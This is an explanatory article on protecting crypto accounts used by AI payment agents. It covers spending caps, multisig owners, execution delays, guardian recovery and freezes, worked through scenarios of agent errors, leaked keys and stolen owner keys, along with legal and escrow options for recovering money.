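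Escrow makes sellers wait until the window closes to be paid. If an agent spends $200 a day with a seven-day window, about $1,400 is tied up at any time, and sellers may raise their prices to cover this. Escrow makes little sense for purchases that cost a fraction of a cent. Like an execution delay, it suits the few larger payments to strangers, but it also lets the seller see that the buyer has the money.

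Reversible tokens would extend the window to every transfer. In 2022 Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed a version of Ethereum's standard token that would let a victim ask a panel of judges to freeze a disputed payment for a few days while the judges decided whether to reverse it. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the contract would trace them and freeze a share in each later account.

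Taking back tokens the thief has already spent is the hard part, because somebody who sold goods to the thief in good faith could lose the payment. Careful sellers would therefore refuse tokens still inside the dispute window or accept them only at a discount. Recently transferred tokens would then be worth less than older ones, and payments would in practice be no faster than those held in escrow. Escrow at least limits the uncertainty to sellers who have agreed to it.

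### Whether an agent's mistake qualifies

Most ways of recovering money assume wrongdoing. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) groups issuers' freezes into official requests, sanctions, money linked to crimes such as fraud and theft, and precautions during technical changes or major incidents. An agent's payment to the wrong supplier does not fit any of these categories.

Card and bank rules also depend on who authorised the payment. In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' electronic transfers, including debit card payments. If a consumer gives someone their card, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The rule was written with people in mind, but if a court applied it to software, the owner would bear the agent's mistakes, and possibly payments that a stranger tricked the agent into making,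 so the owner should tell the bank as soon as they withdraw an agent's permission.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, up to £85,000, for many kinds of domestic transfer they were tricked into making. This rule comes closer to the case of a manipulated agent, since the payment was authorised but somebody lied to get it. It is unsettled whether deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer. The rule doesn't cover honest mistakes, because they aren't fraud.

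A Singapore case shows how courts might treat bad deals made by software. In 2017 a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine led automated programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. The courts sided with B2C2. They judged whether it had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by what its programmer had known, and found that he hadn't been aware of one. This reasoning fits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. It is less clear whose knowledge would count when a language model makes the deal.

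| Way to get money back | A thief steals the agent key | Someone manipulates the agent | The agent errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card dispute | Usually | Unclear | Mainly if the goods are faulty or missing |
| Issuer's freeze | Sometimes, with police help | Sometimes, with police help | Very unlikely |
| Action by a blockchain's council or validators | Only for very large thefts | Only for very large thefts | Very unlikely |
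| Escrow | If the account's rules require it | If the owner objects in time | If the owner objects in time |
| The recipient's goodwill | Rarely | Sometimes | Often the best chance |

Most of the money taken in the Morse code theft from Grok's wallet, which Blockaid valued at about $216,000, was reportedly returned. When an agent pays twice by mistake, the recipient may be an honest supplier who will refund the extra payment after one email, so the owner should first ask for the money back. Many legal systems also let someone who paid by mistake demand the money back, but only from a recipient they can find. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens had sold them within minutes.

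### Who should have the power to freeze

The Binance theft illustrates the case for giving issuers and councils this power, because they stopped over $2 billion that would otherwise have followed the ether out of reach. The objections are about other uses of it. *Major Blockchains Can Freeze Your Funds, Bybit Report Reveals* warns that the same mechanisms let the people behind a blockchain cut users off from their money unilaterally. Governments could also order freezes on people who have stolen nothing, such as journalists.

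Thieves also have reason to target a council's power to move assets. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* notes that the Drift and KelpDAO thefts both exploited weak governance rather than errors in code. Drift's thieves needed only two signatures to take over its council's powers. A council that can move any balance on a blockchain has to guard its keys far better than Drift's did.

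Website operators who sent the Binance thieves' swaps to THORChain earned about $95,000 in fees. They profited from declining to act, even if THORChain's defenders can say that a neutral network shouldn't judge its users.

Errors and appeals seem the most fixable part of the dispute. A UK bank that holds a suspicious payment has to explain itself and decide within days, while a stablecoin block usually lasts until the issuer chooses to lift it. It would help to separate freezing money from returning it, as suits an agent account. An issuer could freeze quickly on good evidence, but the freeze would expire after, say, two weeks unless a court or an independent panel extended it, and only that court or panel could give the money to someone else. Sui and Arbitrum both roughly followed this order, with a quick freeze first and a wider decision afterwards. A slow court could still let a thief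 benefit from the expiry, so the panel would need to be able to extend a freeze within days.

Freezes can hurt agent owners as well as help them, because an agent that sells services to strangers may unknowingly accept stolen stablecoins. An issuer's block applies to the whole address, including money the agent earned honestly. Replacing the keys of a smart contract account doesn't lift the block, because the address stays the same. The agent is safer if it receives payments at a separate address and regularly transfers the balance to the owner's main account, though tracing firms may follow stolen coins to the main account too.

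## One account worked through five failures

The controls on an account affect one another, and a setting that is sensible on its own can defeat another. Take the company that Ana, Ben and Chloe own. Its Safe account holds $200,000, all in USDC, with these settings:

- The agent key can move up to $500 in any 24 hours.
- Any one owner can switch the agent key off at once, but registering a new one takes an owner transaction.
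- An owner transaction needs signatures from two of the three owners, each on a hardware device.
- Every owner transaction waits 24 hours. The first cancellation takes one signature and later ones take two, until a transaction runs and the count goes back to one.
- Three of five guardians can replace owner keys after 48 hours, the same numbers that IPTF uses in its example of a lost phone. The owners can cancel a recovery, but only with an owner transaction.

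Each owner also needs some ether at their own address, because Optimism's guard requires an owner to submit each transaction. MiloTruck and R0bert point out that this blocks services that submit transactions on the owners' behalf. Optimism kept the requirement as a deliberate trade-off.

In each case below, hour 0 is when the failure happens.

### The agent errs

At hour 0 the agent misreads an invoice and sends $500 to the wrong supplier. Any further payment fails until hour 24. If Chloe checks the account at hour 9 and stops the agent, the company has lost $500. Each further day that nobody checks can cost another $500. The losses are the same if a stranger has manipulated the agent.

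The agent can't make a bigger mistake unless people approve it. It could propose a $20,000 payment to the wrong address, and Ana and Ben could sign it without reading it. Chloe would then have 24 hours to cancel it on her own, so the money would leave only if all three owners missed the mistake.

For an honest error, Chloe should shut down the agent's software and leave its key alone. She can restart the software in a minute, but a new agent key takes two signatures and a day.

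### The agent key leaks for 30 hours

The thief takes $500 at hour 0 and another $500 at hour 24. Ben notices at hour 30 and switches the key off, so the loss is $1,000.

Without the switch, the execution delay would hold up the revocation until hour 54, and the thief would take a third $500 at hour 48. Even with the switch, the agent can't work again until about hour 54, because registering its new key still has to wait out the delay.

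### A thief steals one owner key

Suppose the thief has Ben's key. One signature can't move any money, but it can switch off the agent and cancel one owner transaction.

At hour 2, Ana and Chloe sign a transaction that removes Ben's key, registers his new one and turns the agent back on. The thief cancels it just before it could run at hour 26, but can't cancel a second version, which runs at about hour 50.

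Scheduling both versions at hour 2 with the same sequence number saves a day. The company loses no money, but its agent is idle for a little over a day.

### The owners lose two keys

A flood destroys Ana's and Ben's devices and recovery phrases. Chloe can't sign a payment alone. If three guardians approve new keys immediately, the change takes effect at hour 48.

The agent keeps paying small bills in the meantime. If it also goes wrong, it can spend at most $1,000 by hour 48, or $1,500 if the guardians take a day to respond, and Chloe can still switch it off. But large payments stop for longer than the recovery delay. An invoice that the new owners sign at hour 48 must still wait 24 hours, so the supplier gets the money at hour 72 at the earliest.

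### A thief steals two owner keys

A thief can get several keys at once, as happened at Humanity Protocol. The thief in this example now has enough keys for a quorum and schedules two transfers, each for the full $200,000. Chloe has the only owner key that isn't compromised.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief schedules both transfers |
| 9.5 | Chloe has seen the alert and cancels one transfer. Cancelling the other takes two signatures |
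| 11 | Chloe reaches a guardian by phone |
| 20 | The third guardian signs, and the recovery delay starts |
| 24 | The thief runs the remaining transfer and empties the account |
| 68 | The guardians' new owners take over an account with nothing in it |

Even if all the guardians had signed at hour 0, the recovery would have finished at hour 48, a day too late.

Both transfers have the same sequence number, so either can run without the other. If a careless thief numbered them 41 and 42, Chloe could block number 42 by cancelling number 41. The thief would then have to schedule another transaction numbered 41 and wait a day for it before number 42 could run.

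If someone had only tricked Ana and Ben into signing the two transfers, the three owners could cancel both and the company would lose nothing.

### A freeze that the owners can't lift

Cuesta Cañada expects that if unwanted transactions overwhelm a project's queue, the project will skip the timelock and pause everything while a crisis team resolves the problem. The company's account has no such pause. Suppose it gets one that lets any guardian block all owner transactions for 72 hours. Only three guardians together can lift the block early. Recoveries continue during the block.

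At hour 11 Chloe calls a guardian, who starts the freeze, which lasts until hour 83. The thief's transfer is ready at hour 24, but the freeze blocks it. The thief can't cancel the recovery either, because cancelling is also an owner transaction. At hour 68 the guardians' change takes effect and the signatures made with Ana's and Ben's old keys stop counting, so the company loses nothing.

The freeze has to cover the time it takes to gather the guardians as well as the recovery delay. A 50-hour freeze starting at hour 11 would have been slightly longer than the delay, but it would have ended at hour 61, seven hours before the new owners took over, and the thief could have emptied the account in that time.

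Wallets have had freezes like this for years, with different rules for lifting them. One guardian can lock an Argent wallet for five days, and the lock doesn't prevent recovery. Argent's *A new era for crypto security* gives a 48-hour recovery window, which leaves three days to gather guardians. But any guardian can also unlock the wallet. Loopring's *Guardians* describes a rule that requires more than half the guardians to agree to unlock. If a thief has a 5% chance of deceiving each of five guardians, the chance of deceiving at least one is 23%, and the chance of deceiving at least three is 0.12%. But Loopring's lock has no stated end, and any guardian or the owner can start it, so one hostile guardian could trap the money if the others had lost their keys.

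The owners of the company's account shouldn't be able to start the freeze themselves. Letting them do so would save Chloe a phone call, but a thief with one owner key could then use the freeze to delay that key's removal by three more days.

The owners could close the gap in two other ways, but both have larger drawbacks. They could lengthen the execution delay to 72 hours, so that a recovery finishing at hour 68 would come before the theft could execute, but every large invoice would then wait three days. Or the recovery could take effect immediately, as it does in Loopring's wallet. The guardians would then replace the keys at hour 20, but the owners would have no time to object to a dishonest recovery.

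### Building the freeze

Nobody seems to offer this freeze ready-made for a Safe with Optimism's delay. A Safe has one slot for a guard on owner transactions, so the freeze and the delay have to be in the same contract, which somebody has to write and audit. Safe's *setModuleGuard* carries a warning that a broken guard can block an account's transactions. In this account, the owners couldn't remove a guard that rejected everything, because removing it takes an owner transaction. The money could leave only through the agent's allowance, and at $500 a day, emptying the account would take 400 days. A fallback owner could get around this by taking over the account under Optimism's module, which removes the guard.

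The freeze doesn't stop the agent, whose payments go through a module and skip the guard. Safe Foundation's *Introducing Safe v1.5.0* (2025) announced a second type of guard that checks module payments, but Optimism designed its contract for version 1.4.1 and doesn't guarantee how it behaves on other versions. A guard that blocked every module would also block the guardians' recovery. Leaving the agent running under its cap is simpler. If the thief also had the agent key, the thief could take at most $1,500 with it by hour 68, and Chloe can switch the key off long before that.

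### The power it gives guardians

One hostile guardian can now delay the company's large payments for three days. Repeated freezes could be worse than a single long one, as OpenZeppelin's report on Argent's wallets showed, so the contract should let each guardian start only one freeze in any 30 days. This limit still leaves enough protection against theft, since the other guardians can start another freeze if the first expires.

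Three hostile guardians can take everything in the account. Without the freeze, the owners could stop the recovery by scheduling a cancellation by hour 24, which would run before hour 48. The freeze keeps that cancellation from running in time. The guardians become the owners at hour 48 and, after the usual delay, empty the account at hour 72.

Whether the freeze is worth this depends on which group is easier to corrupt. Suppose that the honest side reacts too late one time in five, whoever is attacking, and that a thief has a 5% chance of getting any one key, owner's or guardian's. The chance of losing the account is then

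- without the freeze, 0.73% (two owner keys stolen) plus a fifth of 0.12% (three guardians turned), or about 0.75%;
- with the freeze, a fifth of 0.73% plus 0.12%, or about 0.26%.

The two designs break even when the guardians are as likely to turn against the owners as the owners are to lose two keys. If the owners' figure stays at 5%, each guardian would need about a 9% chance of turning. The freeze is therefore a good choice unless the guardians are nearly twice as easy to corrupt as the owners' devices are to steal from, which may well be true of friends who approve requests by text message.

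The contract could remove most of the risk by letting one owner and two guardians cancel a recovery together, immediately and even during a freeze. If three guardians were hostile, the two honest ones could then stop them with the help of any owner. A thief with two owner keys would still need to deceive two guardians to cancel a recovery. This rule would require extra code, and the owners would need to be able to reach the honest guardians within 48 hours.

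### Timing rules

The timings that matter for this account come down to three comparisons:

1. **Execution delay > time to notice + time to reach one guardian.** Here that is 24 hours against 11.
2. **Freeze > time to gather the guardians + recovery delay.** Here that is 72 hours against 9 + 48 = 57. With Candide's default recovery delay of three days, the freeze would have to last more than 81 hours.
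3. **Recovery delay > time to notice + time to cancel.** If a cancellation has to wait 24 hours in the queue, the owners have only the first 24 of the 48 hours to notice a hostile recovery and sign. ConsenSys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023) considers an account that gives its owner a week to respond to a compromised guardian, and still warns that the owner has to keep watching it.

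Many wallets also make it slow to loosen a rule and quick to tighten one. Argent takes a week to add an app to its trusted list and removes one instantly. Loopring's wallet takes 24 hours to raise a daily limit and lowers one at once. Safe Research's *Guardrail* does the same with its list of contracts whose code a Safe may run as its own, the kind of permission that the Bybit thieves abused. The principle is sound, but anyone who can tighten a rule can also obstruct the account. In the third failure, one stolen key was enough to stop the agent from working for a day.

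A long wait on one action gives little protection if a thief can take the money sooner another way. MultiversX's *Why does it take 20 days to change a guardian* explains that users of that blockchain may need more than 10 days to move staked money (money locked up to earn a return) to a safe account, so a change of guardian takes 20. Copying the 20 days into the company's account would do little against a thief with two owner keys, who could leave the guardians in place and make a plain transfer, which runs after 24 hours.

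### What each control costs

| Control | Failure it answers | Time to act | Cost in normal use | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 cap | The agent errs, or its key leaks | Already in force | Owners sign anything larger | A thief can use up the allowance so that bills go unpaid |
| Switch for the agent key | The same | Minutes after someone notices | None, but a new key takes a day | Anyone with one owner key |
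| Two of three signatures | One owner key stolen or lost | Already in force | Two people for each large payment | Two owners who collude |
| Hardware devices | Malware, or a false proposal from the agent | Already in force | Reading and pressing for each signature | Whoever tampers with the devices |
| 24-hour delay | Owners tricked into signing | One owner can cancel within 24 hours | Large payments arrive a day late | A thief with one owner key can cost the owners a day |
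| Recovery by guardians | Two owner keys lost | 48 hours after the third guardian signs | Keeping five guardians reachable | Three guardians, if the owners don't cancel in time |
| Freeze by guardians | Two owner keys stolen | Minutes after reaching a guardian | None until someone uses it | One guardian can delay payments, and three can take the account |

The freeze also does little harm when two devices go missing and nobody knows whether somebody stole them. The owners can't make large payments then anyway, so a guardian can freeze the account at once.

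### A $200 shopping agent

Gong argues that the aim is to let an owner safely delegate as many actions as possible, not to give the machine the most freedom. For an agent that buys household goods from a $200 balance, the owner can safely delegate nearly everything in the account. Guardians and a multisig would take more effort than the money is worth.

| | Shopping agent | Company account | Trading agent |
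|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | $200 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Limit on the agent | $100 a week | $500 a day | $100,000 of trades a day, at most 1% worse than the market price |
| Owner keys | One | Two of three | Two of three |
| Delay | None | 24 hours on owner transactions | 24 hours on owner transactions, none on trades |
| Guardians | None | Five, with a freeze | Five, with a freeze |
| Most that a leaked agent key costs in 30 hours | $100 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

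The period of the spending cap should match how often the owner checks the account. If the owner checks once a week, a cap of $25 a day lets a thief take $175 before anyone notices and also blocks a $60 pair of shoes. A cap of $100 a week allows the shoes and limits the thief to $100.

The owner should be more careful with automatic top-ups, because the balance then no longer limits how much a thief can take. At $100 a week, a thief who goes unnoticed for a year could take $5,200. Setting the agent key to expire after a month or two prevents this. Argent offers temporary keys that last an hour, three hours or a year, and expects people to use the year-long ones only on smaller wallets.

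If the owner loses the owner key, they can stop the top-ups and let the agent spend the last $200 on groceries. If a thief steals the key, the owner loses the $200. A card with a low limit would serve this owner equally well, and the owner could dispute some purchases.

### A trading agent

A $500 cap or a 24-hour wait would stop a trading agent from doing its job. Its controls have to limit where money can go and how much each trade can lose.

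The crypto lending project Spark assumes that an attacker may fully control the key that gives its investment contracts their everyday orders. The contracts must therefore keep that key from moving value out of the system, and rate limits must hold any losses to a reasonable level. A separate role, the freezer, can stop the key.

Suppose the company's trading agent can swap only between listed tokens on approved exchanges, at no more than 1% below an independent market price. A thief with the agent's key can't send the money away, but might arrange to profit from the other side of each bad trade. If every swap uses the whole balance and loses 1%, half the money is gone after 69 swaps, which software could make in minutes. The company therefore also needs to limit trading volume. With a limit of $100,000 in any 24 hours, the thief can cost the company up to $1,000 in the first 24 hours and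 $2,000 within 30 hours.

The list of permitted trades has to be precise. Safe Foundation's *Fiducia* (2025) presents a guard that lets listed transactions through at once and delays others, by 24 hours in its example. The example list permits a swap function on the exchange Uniswap. The guard checks the contract, the function and the type of call, but not the function's inputs, which include the address that receives the proceeds. Whoever controlled the agent could therefore swap the whole balance and send the proceeds to any address. A trading agent needs a contract that also checks the recipient, the tokens and the price.

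Outside checks could replace some of the waiting. Safe Foundation's *Safe Launches Safenet Beta, Giving SAFE Token a Role in Network Security* (2026) describes a network of validators that check a transaction before a Safe runs it. The owners can still run a transaction that fails these checks, with an additional approval and after a delay. The first checks look for unexpected code, untrusted modules and attempts to change an account's security settings. They would help against a false owner transaction like the one at Bybit, but they don't judge whether a trade's price is fair.

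A freeze shouldn't trap a trading agent in losing positions. Upshift's *Risk and security model* describes a pause in which the operator of an investment vault can still record losses and bring capital back, but can't record gains that might be false. Similarly, the company's agent could be limited during a freeze to repaying loans and selling back into USDC. Software should trigger the freeze. The gap between the agent's prices and the market's is a better signal than a fall in the balance, because honest traders lose money too.

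The owners' side can stay as it was, with a 24-hour delay on withdrawals and rule changes, because neither has to happen as fast as a trade.

These limits don't protect the company from the agent's poor judgement. If the agent puts the whole $200,000 into ether at a fair price and ether falls by 20%, the company loses $40,000 even though the agent broke no rules. The company can reduce that risk by keeping $150,000 in its ordinary account and giving the trading agent $50,000. The same fall then costs $10,000, and the agent has to wait a day for more money.
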